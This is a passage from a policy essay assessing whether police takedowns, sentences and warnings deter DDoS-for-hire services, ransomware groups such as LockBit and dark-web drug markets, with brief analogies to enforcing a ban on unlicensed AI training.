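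Collier and colleagues concluded that court cases have no consistent effect, although the two sentencings in the table appear to have had large ones. This is especially true of the Mirai case, which involved a network of hijacked devices that had launched some of the largest attacks recorded at the time. But other events around the Mirai sentencing may also have disrupted the market, and its apparent effect varied from a 47% fall in attacks on Poland to an insignificant 5% fall in Russia. The vDOS sentencing had no significant effect in the United States, Germany or Poland. None of the five drops coincided with the sentencing of Titanium Stresser's 19-year-old operator, whom a British court gave 24 months in April 2017, although customers had reportedly used his service for 1.7 million attacks.

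But these sentences were short. Mirai's creators cooperated with investigators and got probation and community service, and the British defendant in the vDOS case received a suspended sentence. So the results provide little evidence about what a 20-year sentence would do.

Because the method looks for a drop in attacks first and an event to explain it second, it may also credit the wrong event. For example, the 13 weeks after the HackForums closure include an international operation against booter customers in December 2016, with 34 arrests. Collier and colleagues are cautious about cause and effect for this kind of reason. Differences between countries give their findings some extra support. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell in the United States and Germany but more than doubled in the Netherlands, presumably as revenge on the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

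### Why search adverts may have worked better than sentences

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) ran Google adverts warning that DDoS attacks are illegal. The adverts appeared when people in the UK searched for booter-related terms. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds.

During 2017, attacks grew in both Britain and the United States. The slope of the modelled trend was 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. While the adverts ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British slope fell to −0.1. British attacks stayed nearly flat until August, then jumped and began to grow again.

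The United States is a reasonable comparison because British and American customers use many of the same forums. But this is one campaign in one country, and nobody assigned the adverts at random. The honeypots also count British victims, so the result depends on most of the people who attack British targets being in Britain. That is plausible for gamers, who tend to play against people in nearby time zones. The vDOS sentencing took place in Britain just before the campaign, but its apparent effect there lasted only three weeks. Police in other European countries later ran similar adverts, and Vu and colleagues describe the short-term effects as mixed. The British result is promising but needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

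If the adverts worked, it was probably because they reached people just before their first purchase. Growth seems to have come from new customers, so discouraging them would stop the total from rising even if existing customers carried on as before, which fits the flat British line. A news story about a sentencing reaches people who follow such news, and it is usually about an operator, often in another country. A 15-year-old who wants to win a game may never see it, or may not think it applies to customers.

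The adverts also corrected the mistaken belief that using these websites was legal. In the model of the calculating offender, someone who believes this expects no penalty, so longer sentences for operators don't affect their decision. An advert tells them that a penalty exists. Because it comes from the police and appears in response to their search, it also suggests that the police are paying attention to this particular activity. In that respect it is a little like the visible patrols that reduce street crime, although the actual chance of arrest may not have changed at all.

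Collier and colleagues argue that this was not deterrence in the classical sense. In their view, booting depends on a shared belief that it is harmless and effectively legal, and the adverts undermined that belief. The attack counts don't show whether customers stayed away out of fear or because they didn't want to commit a crime, since the number of attacks would stay flat in both cases.

An AI company with its own lawyers would learn much less from warnings. They might be more useful to investors, who may not realise that the American bill covers them too.

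### The global takedown that began in December 2022

On 14 December 2022, four years after the first mass seizure, the FBI, the NCA and the Dutch police began a larger one. They targeted 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those in operation. US prosecutors charged six people, and the NCA arrested an 18-year-old. A second wave followed in May 2023. Some of Vu's co-authors had helped the police by testing and ranking booters every week, so they were evaluating an operation they had worked on. Bias is less of a worry because their findings are not especially favourable to the operation.

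| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Change in attacks | Down 20–40% for about six weeks | No significant change |

Vu and colleagues measured attacks with two honeypot networks, alerts from the security company NETSCOUT, and the booters' own totals. All four measures fell by a statistically significant amount after the first wave. NETSCOUT's weekly count of the kind of attack most associated with booters fell from about 100,000 to 70,000. Some of this drop may have been seasonal, because attacks often dip around Christmas, though they often rise then too, and the researchers treat their estimate as an upper bound. *Taking Down Booters*, their summary on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, adds that some counts later passed their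 earlier level.

#### How cheaply a booter can restart

Most of the operators who came back bought a new domain. In about three-quarters of cases they kept the old name and changed only the ending, such as from ".com" to ".net". They also set up their new sites faster the second time. When police seized nine of the booters again, the median time between registering a new domain and having a working site was one hour. Some operators also registered domains outside the United States, where it is harder for the FBI to get help from the registration companies. The US share of seized domains fell from 88% in the first wave to 69% in the second, although the second figure is based on only 13 domains.

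Losing customers hurt the booters much more than the time offline. The replacement sites attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the originals. Suppose a booter takes in $3,000 a month. A 19-hour closure costs it about $80, but if revenue falls as much as visits, it loses at least $2,400 every month. The loss is probably smaller, since the customers most willing to pay are the most likely to look for the new address. Still, lost revenue would help explain why 23 operators never came back, even though returning was easy. In one Telegram chat the day after the seizure, a message described illegal income as risky and unsustainable because more police action was coming. Another operator put the booter's source code up for sale, which would have let a buyer open a new one.

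Attacks recovered within six weeks, even though the seized booters lost most of their visitors. Vu and colleagues suggest that new, smaller booters opened and that some customers switched to other services or methods. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, also survived both waves. Many people still wanted to buy attacks after police removed particular sellers, and a new seller needed very little to get started.

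An unlicensed training run would be much harder to restart if officers seized the chips, because the developer would have to find thousands more. Cutting off a rented data centre would be closer to seizing a domain. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, so a developer with a recent copy could resume training wherever enough chips were available.

#### Casual customers and committed ones

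Most visitors to the seized sites seem to have been fairly casual. Only about 2% of visits came through public proxies, which hide a user's address, and none came through Tor, the best-known tool for browsing anonymously. Three-quarters of the addresses that researchers recorded appeared at only one of the seized domains. The rest appeared at several, so at least some customers already knew where else to look.

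The NCA had set up fake booters for people who went looking for one. These sites let visitors register and then showed them a warning. They received about 7,000 visits in two months, but interest had mostly faded after a week. The NCA did this partly to make customers suspect that any new booter might belong to the police. On HackForums, Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest than five years earlier and much less talk of booting being legal. But the number of posts was small, and people who fear arrest may post less.

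By May 2023 the remaining customers were harder to discourage. The second wave of takedowns cut visits to the replacement sites by 70%, but traffic recovered within two weeks. Nine of the 11 booters in that wave had already come back after losing a domain, so it is not very surprising that they all returned again.

The comparison between the two waves doesn't quite show that enforcement becomes less effective when police repeat it, because the second wave was also much smaller and came at a different time of year. The evidence better supports the explanation that the first wave drove out the least committed operators and customers, leaving a more determined group for the second. The same could happen with a training ban. If the first prosecution persuaded most developers to comply, the few holdouts would be those least affected by the next.

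### Operation PowerOFF from 2024 to 2026

The police campaign, known internationally as Operation PowerOFF, has continued. In December 2024, authorities from 15 countries took part in seizing 27 booters and arresting three administrators in France and Germany, according to the National Crime Agency. In May 2025, American authorities seized nine more domains, and Polish police arrested four people. The four allegedly ran six booters that sold attacks for as little as 10 euros, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

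The largest action so far came in April 2026. Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* quotes figures from Europol, the EU's police agency, showing that the action involved 21 countries and 53 domains and included four arrests and 25 search warrants. Police also sent more than 75,000 warning emails and letters to customers. They got the addresses from databases they had obtained, which contained more than 3 million user accounts, according to The Hacker News (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* adds that American and Dutch agencies bought a new round of search adverts.

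These figures suggest that an individual customer runs little risk of prosecution. Even warnings number only about one for every forty accounts, though many accounts are probably duplicates or long abandoned. Greig (2026), in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*, reports that American prosecutors had charged 12 people in eight years while seizing more than 100 domains. Police can't prosecute hundreds of thousands of customers, but they can write to many of them. If the British adverts are any guide, writing to customers may be a better use of police time than a few more trials. However, letters reach people who already have an account, and the adverts seem to have worked mainly on people who didn't.

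The attack counts in *Assessing the Aftermath* end in June 2023, so they can't show whether the later operations worked better. The fact that booters still exist doesn't prove the campaign failed, since there might have been many more without it. But the Justice Department itself said in 2026 that booters had continued to proliferate.

NightmareStresser, for example, kept operating for years after one of its domains appeared on a list of seizures that Krebs on Security (2022), a cybercrime blog, published in December 2022. Security experts later estimated that the service had more than 550,000 users. In September 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had seized the service's domains again. Customers had used it for hundreds of thousands of actual or attempted attacks since 2022, according to Alaska Native News' *FBI Seizes DDoS-for-Hire Domains as Part of Continuing District of Alaska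 Crackdown* (2026). The department declined to say whether anyone had been arrested.

Seizing a domain leaves the operator free to start again, and several of the administrators arrested in Poland in 2025 had run websites that American authorities had already seized. An arrest can interrupt this, but only where the local police are willing to make one. In 2022 the FBI did not seize one booter because its servers and domains were all outside the United States, where a seizure would have been up to the local police.

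## Ransomware groups that work from beyond arrest

Ransomware groups are harder for police to reach than booter operators, because many of their leaders live in Russia. A group breaks into an organisation's network, encrypts the files and demands payment for the key. Most groups also copy the data first and threaten to publish it on a "leak site". They can earn thousands of times more than a typical booter and face much longer sentences. Ransomware is therefore a good case for testing whether severe penalties deter people whom police can't arrest.

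### How LockBit divided the work and the money

LockBit was the largest ransomware group when police moved against it in February 2024. Trend Micro's *Auswirkungen der Operation Cronos auf LockBit* puts its share at 25% to 33% of all ransomware attacks in 2023. A core team wrote the software and maintained the leak site, while independent hackers, called affiliates, broke into victims' networks and kept 80% of each ransom. Affiliates usually collected the money themselves and then passed on the core team's 20%, so the core team had little opportunity to cheat them.

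LockBit attacked more than 2,500 organisations and extorted over $500 million, according to SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026). At the usual split, about $100 million went to the core team and $400 million to affiliates. But the NCA, which obtained LockBit's internal records, identified 194 affiliates and found that up to 114 had apparently never made any money. If the other 80 had shared the $400 million equally, each would have earned $5 million, though the records may not cover LockBit's whole history. Newcomers were more likely to have heard of the successful affiliates, so they may have overestimated what they would earn.

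### What Operation Cronos seized

In February 2024 the FBI, the NCA, Europol and ten other partners took over LockBit's leak site, control panels and source code in Operation Cronos. Europol counted 34 servers, according to Dissent's *Updating* (2024). The World Economic Forum's *LockBit* (2024) adds 28 affiliates' servers, 200 frozen cryptocurrency accounts and a tool for copying victims' data. Police also obtained more than 1,000 decryption keys. A victim who gets a key from the police has less reason to pay, so an attack may earn nothing even if nobody identifies the attacker.

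Police then reopened the leak site and used it to publish information about LockBit. On 7 May 2024 they named its alleged leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a resident of Voronezh, Russia. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that a New Jersey grand jury had indicted him on 26 counts, and OCCRP's *US Charges LockBit Ransomware Mastermind, Offers $10M Reward* (2024) reported that he could face up to 185 years in prison. But Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens, so he had little reason to expect to serve any of that sentence.

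U.S. Treasury's *United States Sanctions Senior Leader of the LockBit Ransomware Group* (2024) announced sanctions the same day that didn't depend on an arrest. They freeze any assets Khoroshev has within American reach and generally prohibit Americans from paying him. An American company that pays a LockBit ransom may therefore break the law. American regulators can pursue victims who pay even while Russia protects Khoroshev from prison, so the sanctions may have reduced his income even if they didn't frighten him.

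### Arrests depended on where the suspects were

By the end of 2024, American prosecutors had charged seven people over LockBit, and police had caught three of them. Mikhail Vasiliev was arrested in Canada in 2022 and Ruslan Astamirov in Arizona in 2023, and both pleaded guilty in July 2024. Israel arrested Rostislav Panev, an alleged developer, in August 2024 and extradited him in March 2025. The other four (Khoroshev, Artur Sungatov, Ivan Kondratyev and Mikhail Matveev) had not appeared in an American court by the end of 2024.

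All seven held Russian citizenship, so nationality doesn't explain why only three are in custody. Those three had left Russia. Seven cases are too few for a statistical test, and investigators may find it easier to identify suspects who live in countries that cooperate. Still, the pattern fits an arrest Europol announced in October 2024, in which police acting at France's request detained a suspected LockBit developer while he was on holiday outside Russia.

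Indictments therefore still restrict people who stay at home, since they can no longer travel safely to many countries. That could matter a lot to a wealthy person who likes to travel, but it is much milder than the punishment for the crimes charged.

### LockBit's attempts to return

LockBit opened a new leak site within a week of the seizure. The NCA said in May 2024 that the group was exaggerating its recovery by listing old victims. By the agency's count, the number of active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69, and monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%. These figures cover less than three months and come from an agency assessing its own operation.

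LockBit announced a fourth version of its software in December 2024. In May 2025 an unknown hacker broke into its control panel and published affiliates' account names and their negotiations with victims. LockBit was one of several groups that stopped naming new victims that spring, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2025). The group launched a fifth version in September 2025.

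That version attracted more business. LockBit named 26 and then 33 victims in two consecutive weeks of June 2026, but only four to ten a week from early August, according to IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026). In August it also claimed to have stolen data from US Bank. The bank said it had no indication of unauthorised access to its network, according to SC Media's *US Bank investigates LockBit ransomware claims of data breach* (2026).

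RansomLook's *Lockbit5*, a page tracking the group, showed 18 new posts in the 30 days to 22 August. All groups together were naming about 920 victims a month that quarter, so LockBit's share was roughly 2%. Cronos and later setbacks seem to have reduced LockBit from the market leader to a minor group, a bigger and longer-lasting effect than any booter seizure had on the market. However, other groups took its place. Google Cloud says Qilin and Akira gained most from the decline of LockBit and several rivals, and Emsisoft's *The State of Ransomware in Q2 2026* reports that Qilin alone claimed 665 victims in the first half of 2026.

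### Operation Endgame and the suppliers

Cronos attacked one group, whereas Operation Endgame, which began in May 2024, attacks the services that many groups use. Instead of breaking into a company personally, an affiliate can buy access from suppliers who infect computers through fake software updates, or rent programs that steal passwords. The figures below come from the police's own account, *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* (Operation Endgame), and, for the latest phase, from *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026).

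| Phase | Main targets | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Several botnets (networks of infected computers) | 4 arrests, 16 searches |
| May 2025 | New malware and successors to the 2024 targets | About 300 servers, 650 domains, 20 arrest warrants |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 servers, 1 arrest |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 servers, 142 domains, over €41 million in cryptocurrency restricted |
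| November 2026 | CastleRAT, Gootloader, StealC | 235 servers, 257 domains |

Between the first two phases, police also used a seized database to trace customers of Smokeloader, a service that sold access to infected computers, and detained five people. These buyers faced a more serious threat than booter customers, who mostly got letters.

There is a decent case for targeting suppliers. One supplier may serve dozens of ransomware groups, and TRM Labs' *New Disruption Opportunities in the Evolving Ransomware Ecosystem* argues that suppliers are less careful about their own security than the groups are. But suppliers can rebuild. The May 2025 phase partly targeted replacements for what police had removed a year earlier, and DanaBot, another malware network, came back after a takedown, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal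 gangs*. In November 2026 police removed 102 StealC servers only five months after the June action, though they may have missed some of these servers in June.

The number of servers seized measures how much work the police did. For booters, researchers could compare weekly attacks with a predicted number, but nobody seems to have published a comparable test of Endgame. That leaves the wider ransomware figures, which are much harder to interpret.

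### Payments fell while the number of named victims rose

The best record of ransom payments over time probably comes from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. It adds up the money that reaches wallets it has linked to ransomware groups and revises each total upwards as it identifies more wallets. The most consistent counts of victims come from websites that record the names ransomware groups post on their leak sites.

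| Year | Payments, first estimate | Payments, later estimate | Victims on leak sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | $1.25 billion | 5,336 |
| 2024 | $813 million | $892 million | 6,129 |
| 2025 | $820 million | Possibly $900 million | 7,902 |
| 2026 | None yet | None yet | Over 4,500 from January to June; 2,760 from July to September |

ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023* gives the first payment figure for 2023, and The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives those for 2024 and 2025. The annual victim counts are from the tracker Ransomware.live, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Top Ransomware Trends of 2025*. For 2026, the first-half figure is from Emsisoft and the third-quarter figure is from the security company GuidePoint. Hinton (2026) called the third-quarter figure a record in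 *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*.

First estimates for each year show that ransom payments fell by about a quarter in 2024 and hardly changed in 2025. News reports described an 8% fall in 2025, but that figure compares the revised total for 2024 with the first estimate for 2025, which will probably rise. A drop in 2024 fits better with the idea that police action reduced payments, since Operation Cronos took place in February of that year, but the decline may since have stopped.

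#### Why the two series can move apart

Chainalysis put the share of victims who paid at 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, while claimed attacks rose by 50%. On those figures, the number of payments fell by about a third, so the average payment must have risen by nearly half to keep the total amount paid flat.

Refusals to pay can also directly raise the number of victims listed on leak sites, because groups often leave out or remove victims who pay. Suppose that groups attack 1,000 organisations and list only those that don't pay. If 60% pay, the sites will list 400 names. If only 30% pay, they will list 700, although the number of attacks is the same. A speaker quoted in SANS Institute's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less* made the same point about the rise in listings.

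This probably doesn't account for the whole increase, because the number of active groups also grew, from 76 to 112 in the year to the third quarter of 2026. But it still makes leak sites a poor measure of how many people police have deterred. The two main trackers each count about 24,270 claims over three and a half years, which suggests that they copy the sites accurately. But the criminals make these claims themselves, and some are false.

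Victims may not even have become less willing to pay. Among GuidePoint's clients, the share who paid fell from 50% to just under 21% in a year, but the later figure represents only about six of 29 organisations. But a Sophos survey found that 48% of victims with encrypted data paid, in line with its four-year average, and a Proofpoint survey covered in SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) found that 54% paid worldwide. The samples differ, and a company that only lost some data may not be comparable with one whose files are all locked.

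#### What could lower payments besides policing

A company with good backups can restore its files without buying a decryption key. SC Media's *Ransomware incidence spike met with plummeting payment rates* suggests that better incident response and stricter regulation slowed payments.

Many groups have also stopped encrypting files and now only steal data, which is quicker but gives victims less reason to pay. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that nearly 25% of victims paid when the group Clop tried this in 2021. Clop had named about 71 victims of its latest campaign by late September 2026, and GuidePoint had not confirmed any payments. The stolen files were mostly engineering documents, which put companies under less legal pressure than customers' personal data does.

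These changes lower G, the gain from a successful offence, for attackers in Russia as much as for attackers in Canada, and they don't depend on anyone fearing prison. The figures don't show that the indictments deterred attacks. Emsisoft goes further and concludes that identifying and indicting leaders has done nothing to reduce the number of victims. That is too strong, because nobody knows how many victims there would have been otherwise.

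### How often cybercrime leads to an arrest

Estimates of the odds of arrest are old and fairly crude. In *To Catch a Hacker* (2018), the American think tank Third Way estimated that about 0.3% of cyber incidents reported to the FBI's complaint centre led to an arrest. Counting unreported incidents, it thought the true rate might be closer to 0.05%. The World Economic Forum repeated the lower figure in 2020 as the likelihood of detection and prosecution in the United States, and people still quote it.

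The estimate uses American data from around 2016, before the large international operations. Many of the reports the complaint centre receives are about ordinary online fraud, so they provide little evidence about ransomware. The estimate also measures arrests, and the conviction rate is presumably lower.

The figure's most important weakness for a study of deterrence is that it is a rate per incident, while a criminal cares about the chance of arrest over a whole career. LockBit had 2,500 victims and roughly 200 affiliates, or about 13 attacks per affiliate. At three arrests per 1,000 attacks, police would catch about 4% of offenders who each carried out 13 attacks. Roughly ten arrests have been publicly announced in the LockBit case, including some suppliers, which suggests a similar level, at about 5% of the number of affiliates.

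A 5% risk of prison is not trivial, but it is an average across people in very different positions. The risk may be much higher for an affiliate in Canada and close to zero for one who never leaves Russia, so the average would be a poor guide to how either behaves.

### Russia's arrests of REvil members

Ransomware groups are safe from arrest at home only as long as their host government wants them to be. In July 2021 the ransomware group REvil attacked the software company Kaseya, and the attack spread to as many as 1,500 businesses. President Biden pressed President Putin to act. On 14 January 2022 the FSB, Russia's security service, announced that, at the request of the United States, it had raided 25 addresses linked to 14 alleged members and seized more than 426 million roubles and 20 luxury cars. Researchers at the security company Trustwave found cybercriminals on forums asking whether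 Russia was still safe for them.

Russia invaded Ukraine less than six weeks later, and cooperation with the United States soon ended. Russian prosecutors went ahead with a narrower case, mainly about stolen payment cards. In October 2024 a court in St Petersburg sentenced four of the men to between four and a half and six years. In June 2025 four others were sentenced to five years each but released, because their time in detention, as Russia counts it, already covered the sentence.

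Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian who carried out the Kaseya attack for REvil, fared much worse. Polish police arrested him in October 2021 as he entered the country, and Poland extradited him to the United States. In May 2024 a Texas court sentenced him to 13 years and seven months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $16 million.

The Russian raids suggest that the FSB could find ransomware suspects quickly when it had a political reason to. Russia still didn't hand anyone over, so the suspects lost only their protection from arrest at home. Russia could also still choose whom to prosecute. In late 2024 its prosecutors charged Matveev, one of the four LockBit suspects beyond American reach, and he reportedly paid fines and lost some of his cryptocurrency.

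A government can therefore use diplomacy to increase the risk of punishment abroad, which is also relevant to any state that might shelter AI developers. It is unclear how much the REvil arrests deterred other Russian criminals. Ransom payments were low in 2022, but the war disrupted many groups that year. Payments reached a record in 2023, after cooperation had collapsed. Offenders who think they may regain protection in a few months have a reason to pause, but not necessarily to quit.

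Safe havens seem to affect who goes to prison more than they affect whether ransomware is profitable. Russia couldn't stop police from seizing LockBit's servers in other countries or giving victims their decryption keys. Ending Russian protection also wouldn't put every offender within reach of arrest. TRM Labs reports affiliates in countries that do extradite, and police can only request the extradition of people whose names they know.

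### Whether distrust deters where prison cannot

Cronos was partly an attempt to get around this problem. LockBit's affiliates were mostly strangers to its leader and depended on his promises to keep them anonymous. When they tried to log in after the seizure, they found a message saying that police had their details. Police also published affiliates' account names on the leak site. Then they named the leader, Khoroshev, who had boasted that nobody could identify him. The U.S. Justice Department has alleged that Khoroshev offered to help the authorities in return for information about his competitors, saying, "Give me the names of my enemies." An affiliate who read this would have had good reason to wonder whether he might trade information about affiliates too.

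The fall to 69 active affiliates suggests that many didn't want to stay. However, Cronos also took away LockBit's servers, and the sanctions made its victims less likely to pay, so affiliates could have left because the business had become worse. ALPHV, another large group, damaged affiliates' trust through its own actions. In March 2024 its leaders apparently disappeared with a $22 million ransom, including the share they owed to the affiliate who carried out the attack.

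If distrust had deterred affiliates from ransomware altogether, activity would probably have fallen across all groups. It seems to have at least changed how affiliates work. Coveware, a company that negotiates with ransomware groups, said in a 2025 summary that the franchise model had not recovered from police disruption. In the third quarter of that year, 47 of 85 leak sites named fewer than ten victims each, which Check Point Research interpreted in *The State of Ransomware* as a sign that more affiliates were working independently. Working alone is presumably less efficient, since an affiliate has to write or buy software that LockBit used to provide.

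But criminals found ways to rebuild trust. RansomHub, which grew quickly in 2024, let affiliates collect the whole ransom and then send its leaders 10%, so the leaders couldn't repeat ALPHV's theft. The market also became concentrated again. The ten largest groups' share of victims rose from 56% in the third quarter of 2025 to 71% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026). Distrust seems to have displaced people from LockBit without deterring many of them from ransomware.

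Cronos may have had a more useful effect on victims. Records seized in the operation showed that LockBit kept data it had promised to delete after payment. A leak of chat logs from another gang, the Silent Ransom Group, later exposed several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of incidents involving only stolen data now end without a payment, partly because nobody can check whether a gang has deleted anything. Each refusal reduces the attackers' income, even if they live where they can't be arrested.

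An unlicensed AI developer would depend less on strangers than a ransomware group does, because most of the people involved would be colleagues at the same company. Its relationships with investors and customers would be weaker. Courts generally won't enforce a contract to commit a crime, so an investor who paid for an illegal training run would have little recourse if the developer kept the money or the model.

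## Drug markets on the dark web and long prison sentences

Ross Ulbricht founded Silk Road, the first large drug market on the dark web. Unlike most of LockBit's leaders, whom Russia protected from long sentences, he lived in the United States, where the FBI arrested him and a judge sentenced him to life in prison without parole. Researchers have daily sales figures for rival markets from before and after that sentence, so his case is an unusually direct test of whether severe sentences deter crime.

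### How the markets work

A dark-web drug market looks much like eBay. Sellers list drugs with prices, buyers pay through the site, and the sellers mail the drugs. Everyone connects through Tor, which hides the site's servers and its users. Buyers on the early markets paid in bitcoin. The operators take a commission and usually hold each payment until the parcel arrives.

A buyer can't sue over a bad batch, so the trade depends on reputation. Buyers rate most purchases, and a long record of good ratings brings a seller more customers. The ratings are public, so researchers can use them as a count of sales and multiply by the listed prices to estimate revenue. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017) suggest in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* that no other police operations have left such complete data.

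### Silk Road and its founder's sentence

Silk Road opened in early 2011. Estimates of its total sales range from about $100 million to $200 million. On 2 October 2013 American authorities shut it down, arrested Ulbricht and seized more than $33 million in bitcoin.

Silk Road's users soon found other places to trade. Within six weeks the number of dealers doubled on one rival market and more than quadrupled on another. Former Silk Road moderators opened Silk Road 2 the following month. A year later it was taking in about $6.6 million a month, not far below the original's estimated $7.5 million a month in 2013. In *Crime displacement in digital drug markets*, the sociologist Ladegaard traced at least 84 of Silk Road 2's active sellers, about 15%, back to the first Silk Road. The real number is probably higher, because he couldn't trace sellers who had changed their names.

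A jury convicted Ulbricht in February 2015, and Judge Katherine Forrest sentenced him to life that May, partly as a warning to anyone thinking of taking his place. The minimum sentence was 20 years, according to Silicon UK's *Silk Road’s Ulbricht Gets Life Sentence*. The maximum under the Sanders–Casar AI bill is also 20 years.

Ulbricht had served a little over eleven years when President Trump gave him a full pardon in January 2025, after a long campaign by his supporters. A sentence without parole can therefore still end early, though few prisoners could count on a campaign like his. Nobody seems to have measured whether the pardon affected the drug markets.

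### Sales went up after the life sentence

In *We know where you are, what you are doing*, Ladegaard (2018) examined whether publicised punishment reduces crime. He collected daily trade data from two large markets for ten months and compared revenue with news coverage of police work and with the dates of Ulbricht's conviction and sentence. Trade increased after both the conviction and the sentence.

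Boston College hosts a press report on the study that gives sales figures for Agora, then the largest market. Within two weeks of the sentence, daily sales by sellers shipping from the United States rose from under $40,000 to over $100,000. International sales rose from $100,000 to $250,000 a day.

Ladegaard thinks the news coverage probably worked as advertising. He gathered 310 articles about Silk Road and similar sites and found that sales were higher in weeks with more coverage, even when the articles were about police action. The British adverts against booters seem to have had the opposite effect, but they reached people already looking for a booter. News about Ulbricht reached millions of people who knew drugs were illegal but may not have known they could order them by post.

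Other explanations are possible. Rising sales could partly have caused the coverage, since journalists write more about a growing trade. Evolution, Agora's main rival, closed in March 2015 when its administrators disappeared with about £8 million in bitcoin, and many of its customers presumably moved to Agora. Because Evolution closed ten weeks before the sentence, this would explain a gradual rise better than a sudden jump. Agora also had frequent technical problems, and if these reduced sales in the week before the sentence, the increase would look larger than it was.

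Ladegaard accepts that the harsh sentence may have prevented an even larger rise. He writes that more newcomers might have joined if the court had acquitted Ulbricht. But a test of severity would have to compare a life sentence with a 20-year sentence, and no data can show what would have happened if Ulbricht had received 20 years.

Forum discussions suggest why users weren't frightened. Users mostly blamed Ulbricht for his own arrest, calling him "careless" and "in over his head". Someone who reads the case that way has no reason to think their own risk has changed. In Becker's terms, users learned that f could be enormous but still believed their own p was close to zero, so the expected punishment hardly changed.

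The study also measures the behaviour of buyers and sellers, while Forrest was mainly warning people who might run a market. The number of markets is a better measure of the effect on them. In a later study, Ladegaard counted the markets on a public list and found 22 in mid-May 2015, two weeks before the sentence, and 25 in March 2016. More might have opened if the sentence had been shorter, but plenty of people were clearly still willing to run one.

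This evidence makes it unlikely that raising the sentence from 20 years to life had a large deterrent effect. It is weak evidence about the effect of introducing a penalty where none existed, because drug dealing was already a serious crime when Silk Road opened.

### Operation Onymous and the nine-week dip

In November 2014, between Ulbricht's arrest and his trial, police from the United States and 16 European countries closed Silk Road 2 and several other markets and arrested 17 people. Europol said more than 50 markets had been closed, but Ladegaard's count of markets fell only from 19 to 12.

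Décary-Hétu and Giommoni studied this operation, known as Onymous, using records from five large markets. Police had closed three of them and left two, Agora and Evolution, alone. The records ran from January 2014 to March 2015 and covered about 7,300 sellers. An independent researcher had collected the data at irregular intervals, with none in some weeks, so Décary-Hétu and Giommoni compared broad trends and did not attempt formal statistical tests.

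Sales fell for about nine weeks, both overall and on Agora and Evolution. Police had seized nothing on those two markets, so the drop there suggests that fear deterred some people. Christmas probably explains part of the drop, since Ladegaard found that trade on Agora dipped over the holiday. Sales rebounded in January, and two months after the operation they were roughly twice as high as before it. The number of active sellers had nearly recovered within about a month.

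Prices hardly changed after Onymous. According to an influential theory by the drug policy researchers Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman, enforcement works like a tax. Sellers raise prices to make up for the bigger risk, and customers buy less. The sellers who carried on after Onymous either didn't feel much more at risk or had too many competitors to charge more. They may also have sent smaller amounts for the same price, which the listings wouldn't show.

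#### Where the sellers went

The two studies seem to conflict on what happened to sellers from the closed markets. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found that only 8% of them were selling on Agora or Evolution 12 weeks later. Ladegaard found that, of 672 sellers active on Silk Road 2 shortly before it closed, 357 were selling on Agora afterwards and 298 on Evolution, with some presumably on both. He suggests that the results differ because the studies covered different markets and used data of different quality.

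Much of the difference probably comes from which sellers each study counted. The 8% applies only to people who had sold exclusively on the closed markets. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni counted sellers who already had an account on a surviving market separately, and 89% of them carried on. Ladegaard's 672 include both kinds. Most sellers without an account on a surviving market disappeared, at least under their old names. Some may have retired, but others could have come back under a new name or returned to dealing in person.

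### Operation Bayonet and the market run by police

AlphaBay later became far larger than Silk Road, with more than 300,000 listings compared with Silk Road's total of about 12,000. In early July 2017 the FBI took AlphaBay down, unusually without announcing it, and the authorities arrested its alleged administrator in Thailand. AlphaBay's users didn't know what had happened, and many moved to a smaller market called Hansa.

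The Dutch police were already running Hansa. They had found its servers after a tip, arranged the arrest of its administrators in Germany, and secretly taken over the site. They kept it open for 27 days and switched off the encryption of private messages to read delivery addresses. On 20 July they closed it and announced what they had done. The FBI then admitted that it had closed AlphaBay. The combined operation was called Bayonet.

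van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, looked for its effects on Dream Market, which became the leading market afterwards. New registrations on its forum rose from about 20 a day to more than 60. The researchers took all 220 sellers who joined in July and August and looked up their history in a search engine for dark-web sellers. It could match them by username or by PGP key, a code that a seller uses to encrypt messages and prove their identity.

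| Where the 220 new sellers had traded before | Share |
|---|---|
| AlphaBay only | 50% |
| Hansa only | 2% |
| Both | 8% |
| No traceable history | 40% |

(The paper's text puts AlphaBay's share at 40%, but its chart and its total of 131 traceable sellers fit 50%.)

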